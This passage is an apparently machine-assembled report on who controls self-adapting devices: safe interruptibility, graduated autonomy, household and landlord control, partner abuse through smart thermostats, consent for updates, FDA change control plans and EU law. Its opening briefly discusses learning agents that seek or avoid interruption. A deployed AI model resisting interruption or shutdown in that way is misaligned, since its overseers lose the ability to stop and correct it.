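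In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed "safe interruptibility" to prevent this. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the aim is to build agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a safely interruptible agent more precisely as one that eventually learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again.

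Whether a device is safely interruptible depends partly on how it learns. Suppose that continuing to heat after five is worth 10 to the controller, a forced stop is worth 0, and the owner stops it half the time. The Q-learning method values each situation by the best action available next, so it uses 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so it averages 5 and learns that starting at five is less worthwhile. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, provided the device can still try out enough actions. Sarsa isn't, although a simple change can sometimes fix it.

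These results cover particular learning methods. A device that can predict interruptions is harder to handle, and the simplified definition in *AI Safety Gridworlds* can fail if the agent knows in advance whether someone will interrupt it.

A device that is indifferent to being stopped may also miss useful information. The owner might be stopping the boiler because he doesn't want it running at five. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence of what a person wants, while safe interruptibility is meant to keep the stop from affecting what the device learns. A home device probably needs both, with one button for "stop now" and another for "don't do this again".

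A device that learns also needs an accurate record of what happened. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command never reaches the thermostat but the controller records it as carried out, the controller learns from a false result. They recommend that the controller read the setting back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

### Earning more authority

Under graduated autonomy, a device starts by making suggestions and gains authority as it proves reliable. Malik describes five levels in Microsoft's network, from software that only advises engineers to software that improves its own procedures. To move up a level, the software must perform well for a minimum period on measures such as successful repairs, unnecessary actions and human overrides. If it fails too often with one type of fault, it automatically loses authority for that type.

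Malik reports that the software resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, and that fewer than 5% of its repairs are unnecessary. These figures are encouraging, but he gives few details of how Microsoft measured them. The network also has professional staff to handle the remaining faults.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar rules for AI agents that assist professionals. An agent gains authority separately for each skill, and only with a person's approval. For it to qualify, the share of its work that people correct must be low, and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this would hold back an agent that made no mistakes from the start, because that share couldn't fall. An agent is demoted automatically when the quality of its work falls.

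Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally inserting test cases to see whether the reviewer catches them. Their small pilot used an AI model to score answer quality and didn't test whether the promotion rules make agents safer.

In a home, a heating controller might earn the right to adjust the bathroom's morning temperature long before it could turn down the whole house for a week. The second skill is harder to prove because the controller gets less practice. If a device has handled *n* similar cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as

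1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 good mornings, this upper limit is about 5%. After ten correctly handled holidays, which could take several years, it is still 26%.

The formula also assumes that the device stays the same. After a major change, such as new software or a relearned timetable, the controller should go back to asking for approval until it has built up a new record.

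## Who holds the controls: the owner, others in the home or the maker?

Control over a household device is usually unequal. Within the home, whoever installed the device has most of the control, and everyone else lives with that person's settings. The maker can override them all by changing the software or closing the servers that the device depends on. A device can therefore be under human control while most of the people it affects have little say. The tracking condition doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify whose reasons count.

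### The person who set it up

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that the person who chooses and installs the devices has the most control over them and may deliberately restrict what others in the home can do. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call this person the pilot user and the others passenger users. Pilots try to accommodate their passengers but put their own needs first.

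*User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the two groups also understand the technology differently. The researchers gave notebooks of tasks to 35 people in 16 shared homes, including the main user and at least one other person in each. A person's role affected how they experienced the devices and what they counted as "smart". The researchers recruited through a smart-home provider's Facebook group, and the homes had 11 to 57 devices, so these were enthusiasts' households. They also cite earlier interviews with people whose partners had set up a smart home as a hobby. Those people mostly dealt with the system when it disrupted their routines, and then complained to their partner.

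The partner in charge is often a man. Aagaard (2022), in *Resisting or embracing the smart home?*, studied 26 people in 15 households and found that mainly men installed and managed the devices. Somebody has to do this work, and the others may be glad to avoid it, so the person who does it isn't necessarily seeking power. But the others then depend on that person for every change.

Software can shut people out even if nobody intends it. For *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 owners of smart-home devices and interviewed eight of them. The *Control in Context* talk quotes a participant whose wife couldn't change any routine the participant had added in one maker's app. A heating controller that learns from everyone who turns its dial could create the same divide if only the person with the app can see what it has learned or undo a change.

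Makers could give each person an account with its own permissions. Zeng and Roesner tested such an app in seven households for a month (*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, 2019). But someone, usually the installer, still has to assign the permissions.

### Tenants, children and guests

In rented homes, the person who controls a device may not live there. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, surveyed 149 people, most of whom rented privately and shared with people outside their family. The table shows who they said owned or managed four kinds of device.

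| Device | Landlord | The person answering | Other residents | Homes with the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart thermostat | 80.3% | 8.5% | 11.2% | 76 |
| Smart lock | 71.0% | 12.9% | 16.1% | 36 |
| Indoor security camera | 50.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 30 |
| Smart speaker | 12.2% | 43.3% | 44.4% | 90 |

The survey counted owning and managing devices together, so some of these landlords may have bought a thermostat and left the tenants to run it. Still, 52.3% of residents had received no details about the devices in their home. A tenant who doesn't know that the thermostat learns, or that the landlord can adjust it remotely, can't tell whether a room is cold because the thermostat is faulty or because the thermostat or the landlord lowered the setting.

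People disagree about how much control a landlord should have. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) records reactions to imagined uses of home cameras, including to enforce a lease. One participant had no objection if the rental agreement allowed it. Another, who had managed apartments for many years, said that landlords enforce most agreements loosely and that using cameras this way would be micromanaging. A device that enforces every clause would remove that leniency even if the lease stayed the same.

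Children rarely choose the devices they live with. Sun, Brooks and Schaub interviewed 23 parents for *Child Safety in the Smart Home*, and these parents had considered physical danger and privacy before buying devices. The study can't show what the children wanted because the researchers interviewed only parents. A controller could give a child some say within limits, for example by letting her warm her own bedroom by two degrees but not switch off the heating.

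Guests may have too little control or too much lasting influence. A visitor may not know that a camera is recording, or how to turn up the heating. But in Yang and Newman's study, a change made for a visiting daughter became part of a Nest thermostat's daily schedule. A guest setting could let visitors change the temperature without the thermostat learning from the change or keeping it after they leave.

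### Control as abuse

Some people use household devices to frighten or control a partner. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed three survivors of such abuse and 17 people who support survivors. The interviews covered 39 cases, ranging from hidden GPS trackers to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. The researchers also cite reports of abusers using a smart thermostat to turn off the heating in winter.

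The interviews revealed 21 barriers to stopping the abuse. Survivors struggled to prove what was happening, partly because the devices rarely showed any sign of misuse. Stopping the abuse was nearly impossible for those still living with the abuser. Many of the people survivors turned to for help had no training in this kind of abuse. An abuser who set up the devices can keep access after moving out, because the accounts are in his name.

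Self-adaptation could make the abuse easier to hide. An abuser who turns the heating down to 14 degrees can blame a learning thermostat's software, and the survivor may not be able to tell whether that is true. With a plain thermostat, she would know that somebody had turned it down. A record of who or what made each change would help, but an abuser with access to it could see that she had checked it or turned the heating back up. A dial that works without an account is safer in this respect, as long as nobody can lock it remotely.

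It is unclear how common abuse through household devices is. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* reports on a representative sample of more than 4,500 Australian adults, 51% of whom had experienced some form of abuse through technology. For 37% of those, or about 19% of the whole sample, the abuse happened in an intimate relationship. These figures include abusive messages and phone tracking. Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to the specialist technology and economic abuse team at Refuge, a British charity, rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. That increase also covers much more than household devices, and some of it may come from greater awareness. Brodie says that disclosures of device misuse continue to grow, but gives no separate figure.

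### Living with conflicting values

An owner can come into conflict with a device even when no one else is involved. For *Dramatic Things*, Cila, Lupetti and colleagues hired four professional actors to spend a day improvising scenes as household devices and their user. In one scene, a woman had told her coffee machine to give her no more than two cups a day. On a snowy April afternoon she wanted a third, and the machine refused. She experienced the limit as the machine's rather than her own, and was most upset that she couldn't explain that the day was an exception.

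In another scene, a thermostat needed the curtains closed to keep the room cool, while a flowerpot needed them open for its plant. With nobody home to decide, the two devices opened and closed them until the curtains broke. When the user was home, he moved the plant twice and bargained over the curtains, then complained that he was working for the devices.

The researchers concluded that the user should always have the final decision, but that someone who constantly overrules an energy-saving device loses the savings they bought it for. They want products to reveal the values built into them, including those that serve the maker. For example, buyers could learn before purchase that a thermostat resists settings above 20 degrees, and the thermostat could then explain each refusal. Actors played the devices in the study, which probably made the conflicts more personal than they would be with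 real devices. The researchers left out conflicts between several users because they considered them too hard to resolve automatically.

With language models, each person in a household can now have their own agent, meaning software that acts on their behalf, or everyone can share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. On average, one shared agent produced better results for the group in every setting.

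The group bookings are closest to family life. Between 4 and 16 people shared a food order or a trip, and one made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent shared by the group fulfilled the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents that could message one another. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, could that agent see the request when it placed the order. In 65% to 77% of the runs with separate agents, at least one agent also made an edit that went against the request.

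The researchers reran the failed bookings with a simple rule that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. Separate agents can therefore do well if somebody designs the rules for how they work together.

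None of the four settings was a home, and the study measured results rather than who had power. In the simulations, the shared agent received every person's request on equal terms. In a real household, it might take instructions from whoever installed it, and better coordination could then leave everyone else with even less say. A family that uses one shared agent should at least let each member give it goals directly and see whose goals it followed.

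### How makers keep control after the sale

A maker keeps control in several ways, including remote updates. The device regularly checks the maker's server for new software, downloads it and verifies a digital signature that proves it came from the maker. The device then installs the software and restarts. This check prevents criminals from installing their own software, but it usually prevents the owner from doing so too.

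A device may also depend on the cloud, meaning servers that the maker owns or rents. When someone uses a phone to change the heating, the command may travel to a distant data centre and back to a boiler in the next room. The software that learns the family's habits may run there too. If the connection fails, the owner may lose those functions even though nothing in the house is broken. The maker can also end support, which means it stops supplying updates and may switch off the servers.

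Schulz and Dankert (2016), in *'Governance by Things' as a challenge to regulation by law*, compare a maker's power over its devices with lawmaking. People can disobey a law and argue their case afterwards, but rules written into software are enforced automatically. Their example is the freelance website Upwork, which introduced a global minimum wage by changing its code, while Germany's legal minimum wage took a long political struggle. Similarly, a maker that blocked thermostat settings above 22 degrees would in effect impose an energy law on its customers, who could neither vote on it nor appeal against it.

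### A hub, a bed and a car

The Revolv hub cost about $300 and let people control lights, locks and other devices from different makers. Nest, which belonged to Google's parent company, bought Revolv in 2014 and stopped selling the hub. Nest later announced that it would close the service on 15 May 2016, and after that date neither the hub nor its app worked, although the hardware was sound. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated but took no action, partly because few people had bought the hub and Nest had offered refunds. The refunds did not restore the home setups that owners had built around the hub.

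On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies, disrupted beds made by Eight Sleep. The company's Pod, which costs more than $2,000, heats and cools a mattress, and some versions also raise it. The controls depended on Amazon's servers, so the failure left some beds too hot or stuck in a raised position, owners reported, even though nobody had decided to change them. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and within days the company released a backup mode that it could evidently have built earlier, which lets a phone control the bed directly over Bluetooth.

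The Jeep case was more dangerous. Over the weekend of 11 October 2025, the company sent a software update to some Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and some lost power while people were driving them. Jeep withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. Drivers couldn't reliably check the update by starting the car in the driveway, because the fault didn't always appear at once, and testing it on the road wasn't safe.

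The cases call for different protections. Revolv owners needed a hub that could work without the company, and Eight Sleep customers needed the same from their beds for one night. Jeep drivers needed better testing and a way to restore the earlier software, because working offline would not have helped a car that had already installed the update.

### Should updates need the owner's consent?

The best argument for installing updates without asking is that many owners never install them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a weakness in Windows. About eight weeks later, the WannaCry attack used that weakness to lock more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

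In July 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles but couldn't repair them remotely, so it posted USB sticks to owners, who had to install the patch themselves or visit a dealer. An automatic update would have protected far more cars in the first week.

An invented example shows the size of the delay. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 heating controllers, and each week 10% of the owners who still need a security patch install it. The share left open after *n* weeks is

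0.9^*n*

After eight weeks, 43% of the controllers, or about 43,000, are still open to attack. This puts other people at risk as well as the owners, because criminals can use hijacked devices to attack others. That weakens the claim that refusing a security patch is a private choice.

But a faulty update sent to every controller on the same night could leave all 100,000 homes cold. The maker can reduce this risk by first sending the update to 1% of homes and waiting two days for reports of trouble. A fault would then affect 1,000 homes, and most of the others would wait only two more days for the patch.

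Asking owners for consent would do little to stop faulty updates, because owners can't inspect the code and would have no reason to refuse. Consent matters more when an update works as intended but changes what the device does. For example, when Amazon automatically upgraded customers to Alexa+, they could tell the two versions apart and say which they preferred.

It therefore makes sense for the need for consent to depend on the type of change. A sensible set of rules for a heating controller might look like this:

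| Type of change | Default | What the owner can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves behaviour alone | Installs automatically | The hour, within a few days |
| New way of learning or choosing temperatures | Waits for consent | Whether to accept it, with a way back |
| New use of household data | Waits for consent | Whether to accept it, without losing the heating |
| Removal of a function or end of support | Long notice | Whether to keep using the device locally |

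The main difficulty is that makers often bundle security patches with other changes, so an owner who wants the patch also has to accept a new assistant or a new use of data. Separate packages would solve this, but the maker would have to test and support more versions. That cost could be serious for a small firm, which might end support earlier as a result. A few security patches also have to change how the device behaves, for example by switching off an unsafe function. The maker could install these immediately if it explained what had changed.

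Requests for consent usually go to the account holder, who may be a landlord or a former partner. Showing them on the wall unit would reach more of the people affected, but the maker would still have to decide whose answer counts.

### Local operation, open standards and access to data

Local operation gives the strongest protection against a lost connection or the maker closing. In October 2025, Google ended app support for its first two generations of Nest Learning Thermostat, including the 2011 model whose owners Yang and Newman had studied. Owners could no longer control them by phone, but the thermostats still ran the heating and the dial still worked, a much smaller loss than Revolv's owners suffered. Devices that run locally can still receive security patches. The maker of such a device gives up some convenience and probably some income from subscriptions.

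Zaidi and colleagues describe a range of control, from a button on the device through local hubs to the maker's cloud and services that cover several brands. People switch between these depending on convenience and how reliable they think each one is. When something fails, they often return to the physical controls, which they can't do if the device has no working buttons.

Open standards, one of Kuilman's remedies for entrenchment, would also help owners if a device's maker closed or behaved badly. Matter, a standard backed by Apple, Google and Amazon among others, aims to bring shared control onto the home network. According to Zaidi and colleagues, makers still offer only some of their devices' functions through it, so it has made little difference to the controls people see. A heating controller might let any app set the temperature but keep its learned timetable in the maker's own app.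 The standard would then protect the owner's control of the temperature, which a plain thermostat already gave, but not of the timetable.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data that their use generates. They can get this data for free and have the maker pass it to another company. A family could therefore send its temperature readings and dial changes to a rival service, which could work out a new timetable. Products that go on the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible to the user by default, where that is relevant and technically feasible.

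The right generally excludes information that a maker derives from the raw data with its own complex algorithms, so it might not cover a learned timetable. In some cases, makers can also restrict access to protect trade secrets. Even with access to the data, the family may not control the device, because the Act gives them no general right to refuse an update or to run the controller without the maker's servers.

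The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a connected service for it. A tenant may qualify if the lease covers the thermostat. A child, a guest or a partner who isn't named in any contract probably doesn't, even if they made most of the recorded dial changes.

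## Can regulators approve a device's changes before it makes them?

Regulators can approve a device's changes in advance if the maker can describe them and explain how it will test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves such plans for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act allows something similar. But few devices have a plan, and a plan can't cover changes that nobody foresaw. For most household devices, no regulator approves even the original product. For example, the maker of a heating controller usually declares for itself that the product meets EU rules.

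### Approval of a product that stays the same

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. If a later change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to apply again. This works for a hip implant, but it is slow and expensive for software that could improve every few months.

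Makers may respond by freezing the software, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. But Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that a frozen model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator doesn't let medical devices learn while in use. A maker that retrains a model on new data has to submit it for review if its performance differs significantly from that of the registered version. As described, the rule applies even when the performance is better.

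### What a change plan contains

The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The maker can then make any change the plan describes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan's methods. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which an earlier version (FDA, 2024) describes in detail.

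The plan begins with a short list of specific changes. For each one, the maker states whether software will make the change automatically or a person will take part. The maker also states whether every device will change the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. It must also say how often the change will happen, which can range from once a year to continuously. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests defining boundaries the software may not cross.

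The next part of the plan is a protocol for making and testing each change. It covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance, deliver the update, and tell users about it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers so they can't tune the model to the test. If a new version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

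To protect against drift, the protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a skin scanner catches 90% of cancers, and the maker accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the last version. After six updates, the scanner could catch only 84%, although it passed every test. If the maker also rejects any update more than one point worse than the original, the scanner can't fall below 89%.

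The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient who has received an imaging drug. The maker's plan allows it to speed up detection if the system still catches enough cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as before, so the maker can release it without applying again. But the maker has to submit a new application to use a different dose of the drug, because the plan didn't include that change and it could affect safety.

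A plan also can't give the device a new purpose, and it usually can't extend the device to other diseases or patients. The FDA may go to court to seize products or stop sales if a maker departs from its plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. Before release, the maker also had to check that it performed no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

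### Few plans, and little learning after sale

Most AI-enabled medical devices have no predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found 43 plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. However, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 22 in radiology alone in 2025. These two counts total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found across all three years.

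Inconsistencies in the FDA's records may explain some of the difference. For about a quarter of the radiology devices with plans, the agency's database did not match the device's published summary. The share of devices with a plan is therefore uncertain, but clearly a minority.

Patients may not notice a change made under a plan if it is announced only in the instructions, since few people reread the instructions for a device they already own. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans publicly described how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, sometimes along with other methods, and only 33% used a message on the device's own screen.

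Even devices with a plan rarely learn by themselves after sale. The FDA allows plans for continuous learning, but *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked. Their makers retrain them, test the result and release a new version. In the terms used for household devices, this counts as replacing software from outside rather than self-adaptation.

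Continuous learning is also hard to test, because the model and the patients can both change. FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose separating three effects. In a simplified, invented example, two versions of a model take last year's test and this year's:

| | Last year's test | This year's test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 84% |
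| New version | 76% | 87% |

The maker could report that accuracy rose from 80% to 87%, but four of those seven points come from an easier test, since the old version also scores four points higher on it. Burgon and colleagues call these four points "potential" and the other three "learning". The new version also scores four points lower than the old one on last year's cases, which is a loss of "retention". In their simulations, learning and retention stayed stable when the patient population changed gradually, but when it changed quickly, improving one reduced the other.

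### A pump that works out its own doses

Automated insulin delivery shows how a regulator can approve a device that adapts every day. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, but too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. In May 2023, the FDA cleared Beta Bionics' iLet Bionic Pancreas, which works out every dose itself, for people aged six and over.

To start the pump, the wearer enters only their body weight. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and the pump adjusts its background and correction doses to match. It also learns how much insulin the wearer needs at meals. The wearer tells the pump whether a meal is breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether it is bigger or smaller than usual. The pump then adjusts later doses based on how their glucose responded.

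The maker wrote the rules for how the pump adapts, and the FDA reviewed them before sale. Wearers can choose one of three glucose targets (110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre), usually with a clinician's advice. They can disconnect the pump and go back to injections, but they can't order an extra dose or correct what the pump has learned. Not allowing extra doses prevents wearers from adding insulin to a dose that is already working. But wearers who are about to run for an hour can't set the pump to allow for the run. They can only raise the target, eat something or disconnect.

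In 2022, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group reported a 13-week trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It randomly assigned 219 people to the pump and 107 to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. People with the pump also spent about 2.6 hours more per day in the recommended glucose range.

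Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the pump, at 17.7 events per 100 person-years compared with 10.8, but there were too few events to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The trial tested the pump as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning.

The pump changes its settings but not the program that calculates them, much like a learning heating controller. The FDA could therefore approve the method without knowing each dose in advance. It also helps that the sensor soon shows whether a dose was wrong.

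Some implants give the clinician more control than this pump does. In February 2025, the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which adjusts an electrical current in response to signals from the patient's brain. The clinician sets the lowest and highest current for each patient, and the implant can adapt only within that range.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

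The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Some medical devices and toys can fall into this category. AI that sets a heating timetable or runs a loudspeaker or robot vacuum cleaner probably doesn't, because it has no safety function and the maker can usually assess the product without an outside body. AI that decides when to shut off the gas might qualify.

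Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it safely, with a button or something similar. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

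These requirements match much of what the theory of meaningful human control calls for, but they assume a capable supervisor. Organisations such as hospitals that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this duty survived the latest reform. But the Act exempts people who use a system privately, so a family using an AI device at home has no duty to ensure competent supervision and no right to training.

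Under Article 3 of the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes that the maker defined in advance and included in its technical documents. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this definition has to be. A maker could write "the model will improve with use", and it isn't clear whether an assessor would have to reject that.

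Article 15 also requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased output shapes the data the system learns from next. The controller that made a bedroom colder and counted silence as approval had a similar problem, but the rule would cover that controller only if it were high-risk.

### Delayed duties

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028.

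Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. This duty matters for voice assistants, but it doesn't give owners any control over how an assistant changes.

Makers of medical devices may have fewer duties under the AI Act. Freyer and colleagues report that the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where medical device law protects people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly delayed the requirements instead of fixing this. The delay gives standards bodies time to define what makers have to do, but buyers of these products will wait almost two more years for a legal right to Article 14's safeguards.

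### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters more for ordinary household devices. It covers most products that connect to another device or network, including heating controllers, loudspeakers and robot vacuum cleaners. Medical devices and cars have separate rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any weakness that attackers are already exploiting. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their makers substantially modify them.

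Makers will have to provide security updates throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must normally be at least five years, and buyers must be able to see when it ends. A heating controller can easily last fifteen years, and a maker that expects its product to last longer than five years should support it for longer.

The Act requires security updates to install automatically by default where appropriate, but owners must be able to postpone them or opt out. Makers must also deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This would stop a maker from withholding a security patch until the owner accepts a new assistant, but the Act doesn't require the owner's consent to add the assistant.

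Owners must also be able to reset a device to its original state. This lets them remove unwanted behaviour without relying on the maker's goodwill, but it also erases everything useful the device has learned, and it might not restore an older version of the software.

| Everyday device | EU rules that bear on its changes | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller, robot vacuum cleaner | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, other duties from December 2027 |
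| Voice assistant | Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's duty to disclose AI | As above, with disclosure since August 2026 |
| Toy with high-risk AI | Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | Medical device law and the AI Act's high-risk duties | Medical device law now, AI Act from August 2028 |
| Car | Vehicle law, including UN Regulation 156 | All new cars since July 2024 |

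### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the EU and many other places. A maker needs a certificate, valid for three years, showing that it manages updates properly. The maker must record which software each vehicle runs and check whether an update affects anything authorities approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update.

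For updates sent over the air, the carmaker has to tell the user what the update is for, what will change and how long it will take. If installing the update while driving isn't safe, the car must prevent it. If installation fails or stops halfway, the car must go back to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

These rules might not have prevented the Jeep failures of October 2025. The United States doesn't apply the regulation and relies on carmakers to certify their own vehicles. Even where the regulation applies, the rule on restoring an earlier version covers failed installations, but the Jeep update installed and some cars lost power later. A stronger rule would let the driver restore the earlier software for a few weeks after any update, unless the earlier version was unsafe.

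Regulation 156 is also written for software changes that the maker sends, so it would be a poor fit for a car that rewrote its own driving software between updates.

### Should a plan cover changes nobody foresaw?

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome change plans but think they don't solve the main problem. A plan covers only changes that the maker can anticipate when applying for approval, and makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them. Such plans therefore don't suit diagnostic models that keep learning from new data, or AI agents that look up information in databases that other people update. The proposed reform of EU medical device law would introduce change plans in the EU too, with the same limit.

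The reply is that this limit keeps people in control. The tracing condition requires somebody to be able to understand what a device can do, and a plan forces the maker to work that out before the device changes. An unforeseen change goes back to people who can judge it, rather than being forbidden. Wood's argument about weapons supports this reply, because limits set in advance give control only if the person setting them can roughly foresee how the machine will behave.

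The reply is convincing when mistakes stay hidden for a long time. If an updated scanner misses a small cancer, nobody may find out for years, so it is reasonable to test every kind of change first. The reply is weaker when waiting does harm. If a hospital replaces its scanners and the software becomes less accurate on the new images, patients are worse off until the maker gets permission to retrain the software.

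The insulin pump suggests a compromise in which regulators approve a method of adapting and set firm limits on it. They can do this when a sensor quickly shows whether each change worked and the device can correct a mistake before it does serious harm. Home heating mostly meets these conditions, since a thermometer shows within an hour or two that a room is too cold. A language-model assistant doesn't, because it does too many things for anyone to measure them all.

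The FDA is considering a different approach for medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The agency may also evaluate these devices somewhat like doctors, who have to prove their competence but don't have to list every future decision.

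Approving changes in advance could allow much more adaptation, but it relies on monitoring that is still weak. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because makers don't have to report one. The public summaries of radiology plans also included neither continuous monitoring nor a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Until regulators require both, it seems safer to review unforeseen changes first, at least where a mistake could seriously injure someone.

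## Who answers for harm done by a device that has changed itself?

In the EU, the maker will usually have to pay if a device injures someone after changing itself, provided the device went on the market after 9 December 2026. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years over the separate question of whether anyone deserves blame. Some think learning machines cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Others think somebody usually is responsible, but people often blame the wrong person. Makers can sell most household devices without anyone approving the devices' later changes, so these questions tend to come up only after an injury.

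### The responsibility gap

The argument that some harms have no responsible person comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator or the maker usually meets this condition.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the maker can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
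4. Society won't give up such machines.

If all four are true, there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

Matthias supports the second premise with the idea that an operating manual transfers control to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and someone who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for that. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn down their house with a candle that worked normally are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

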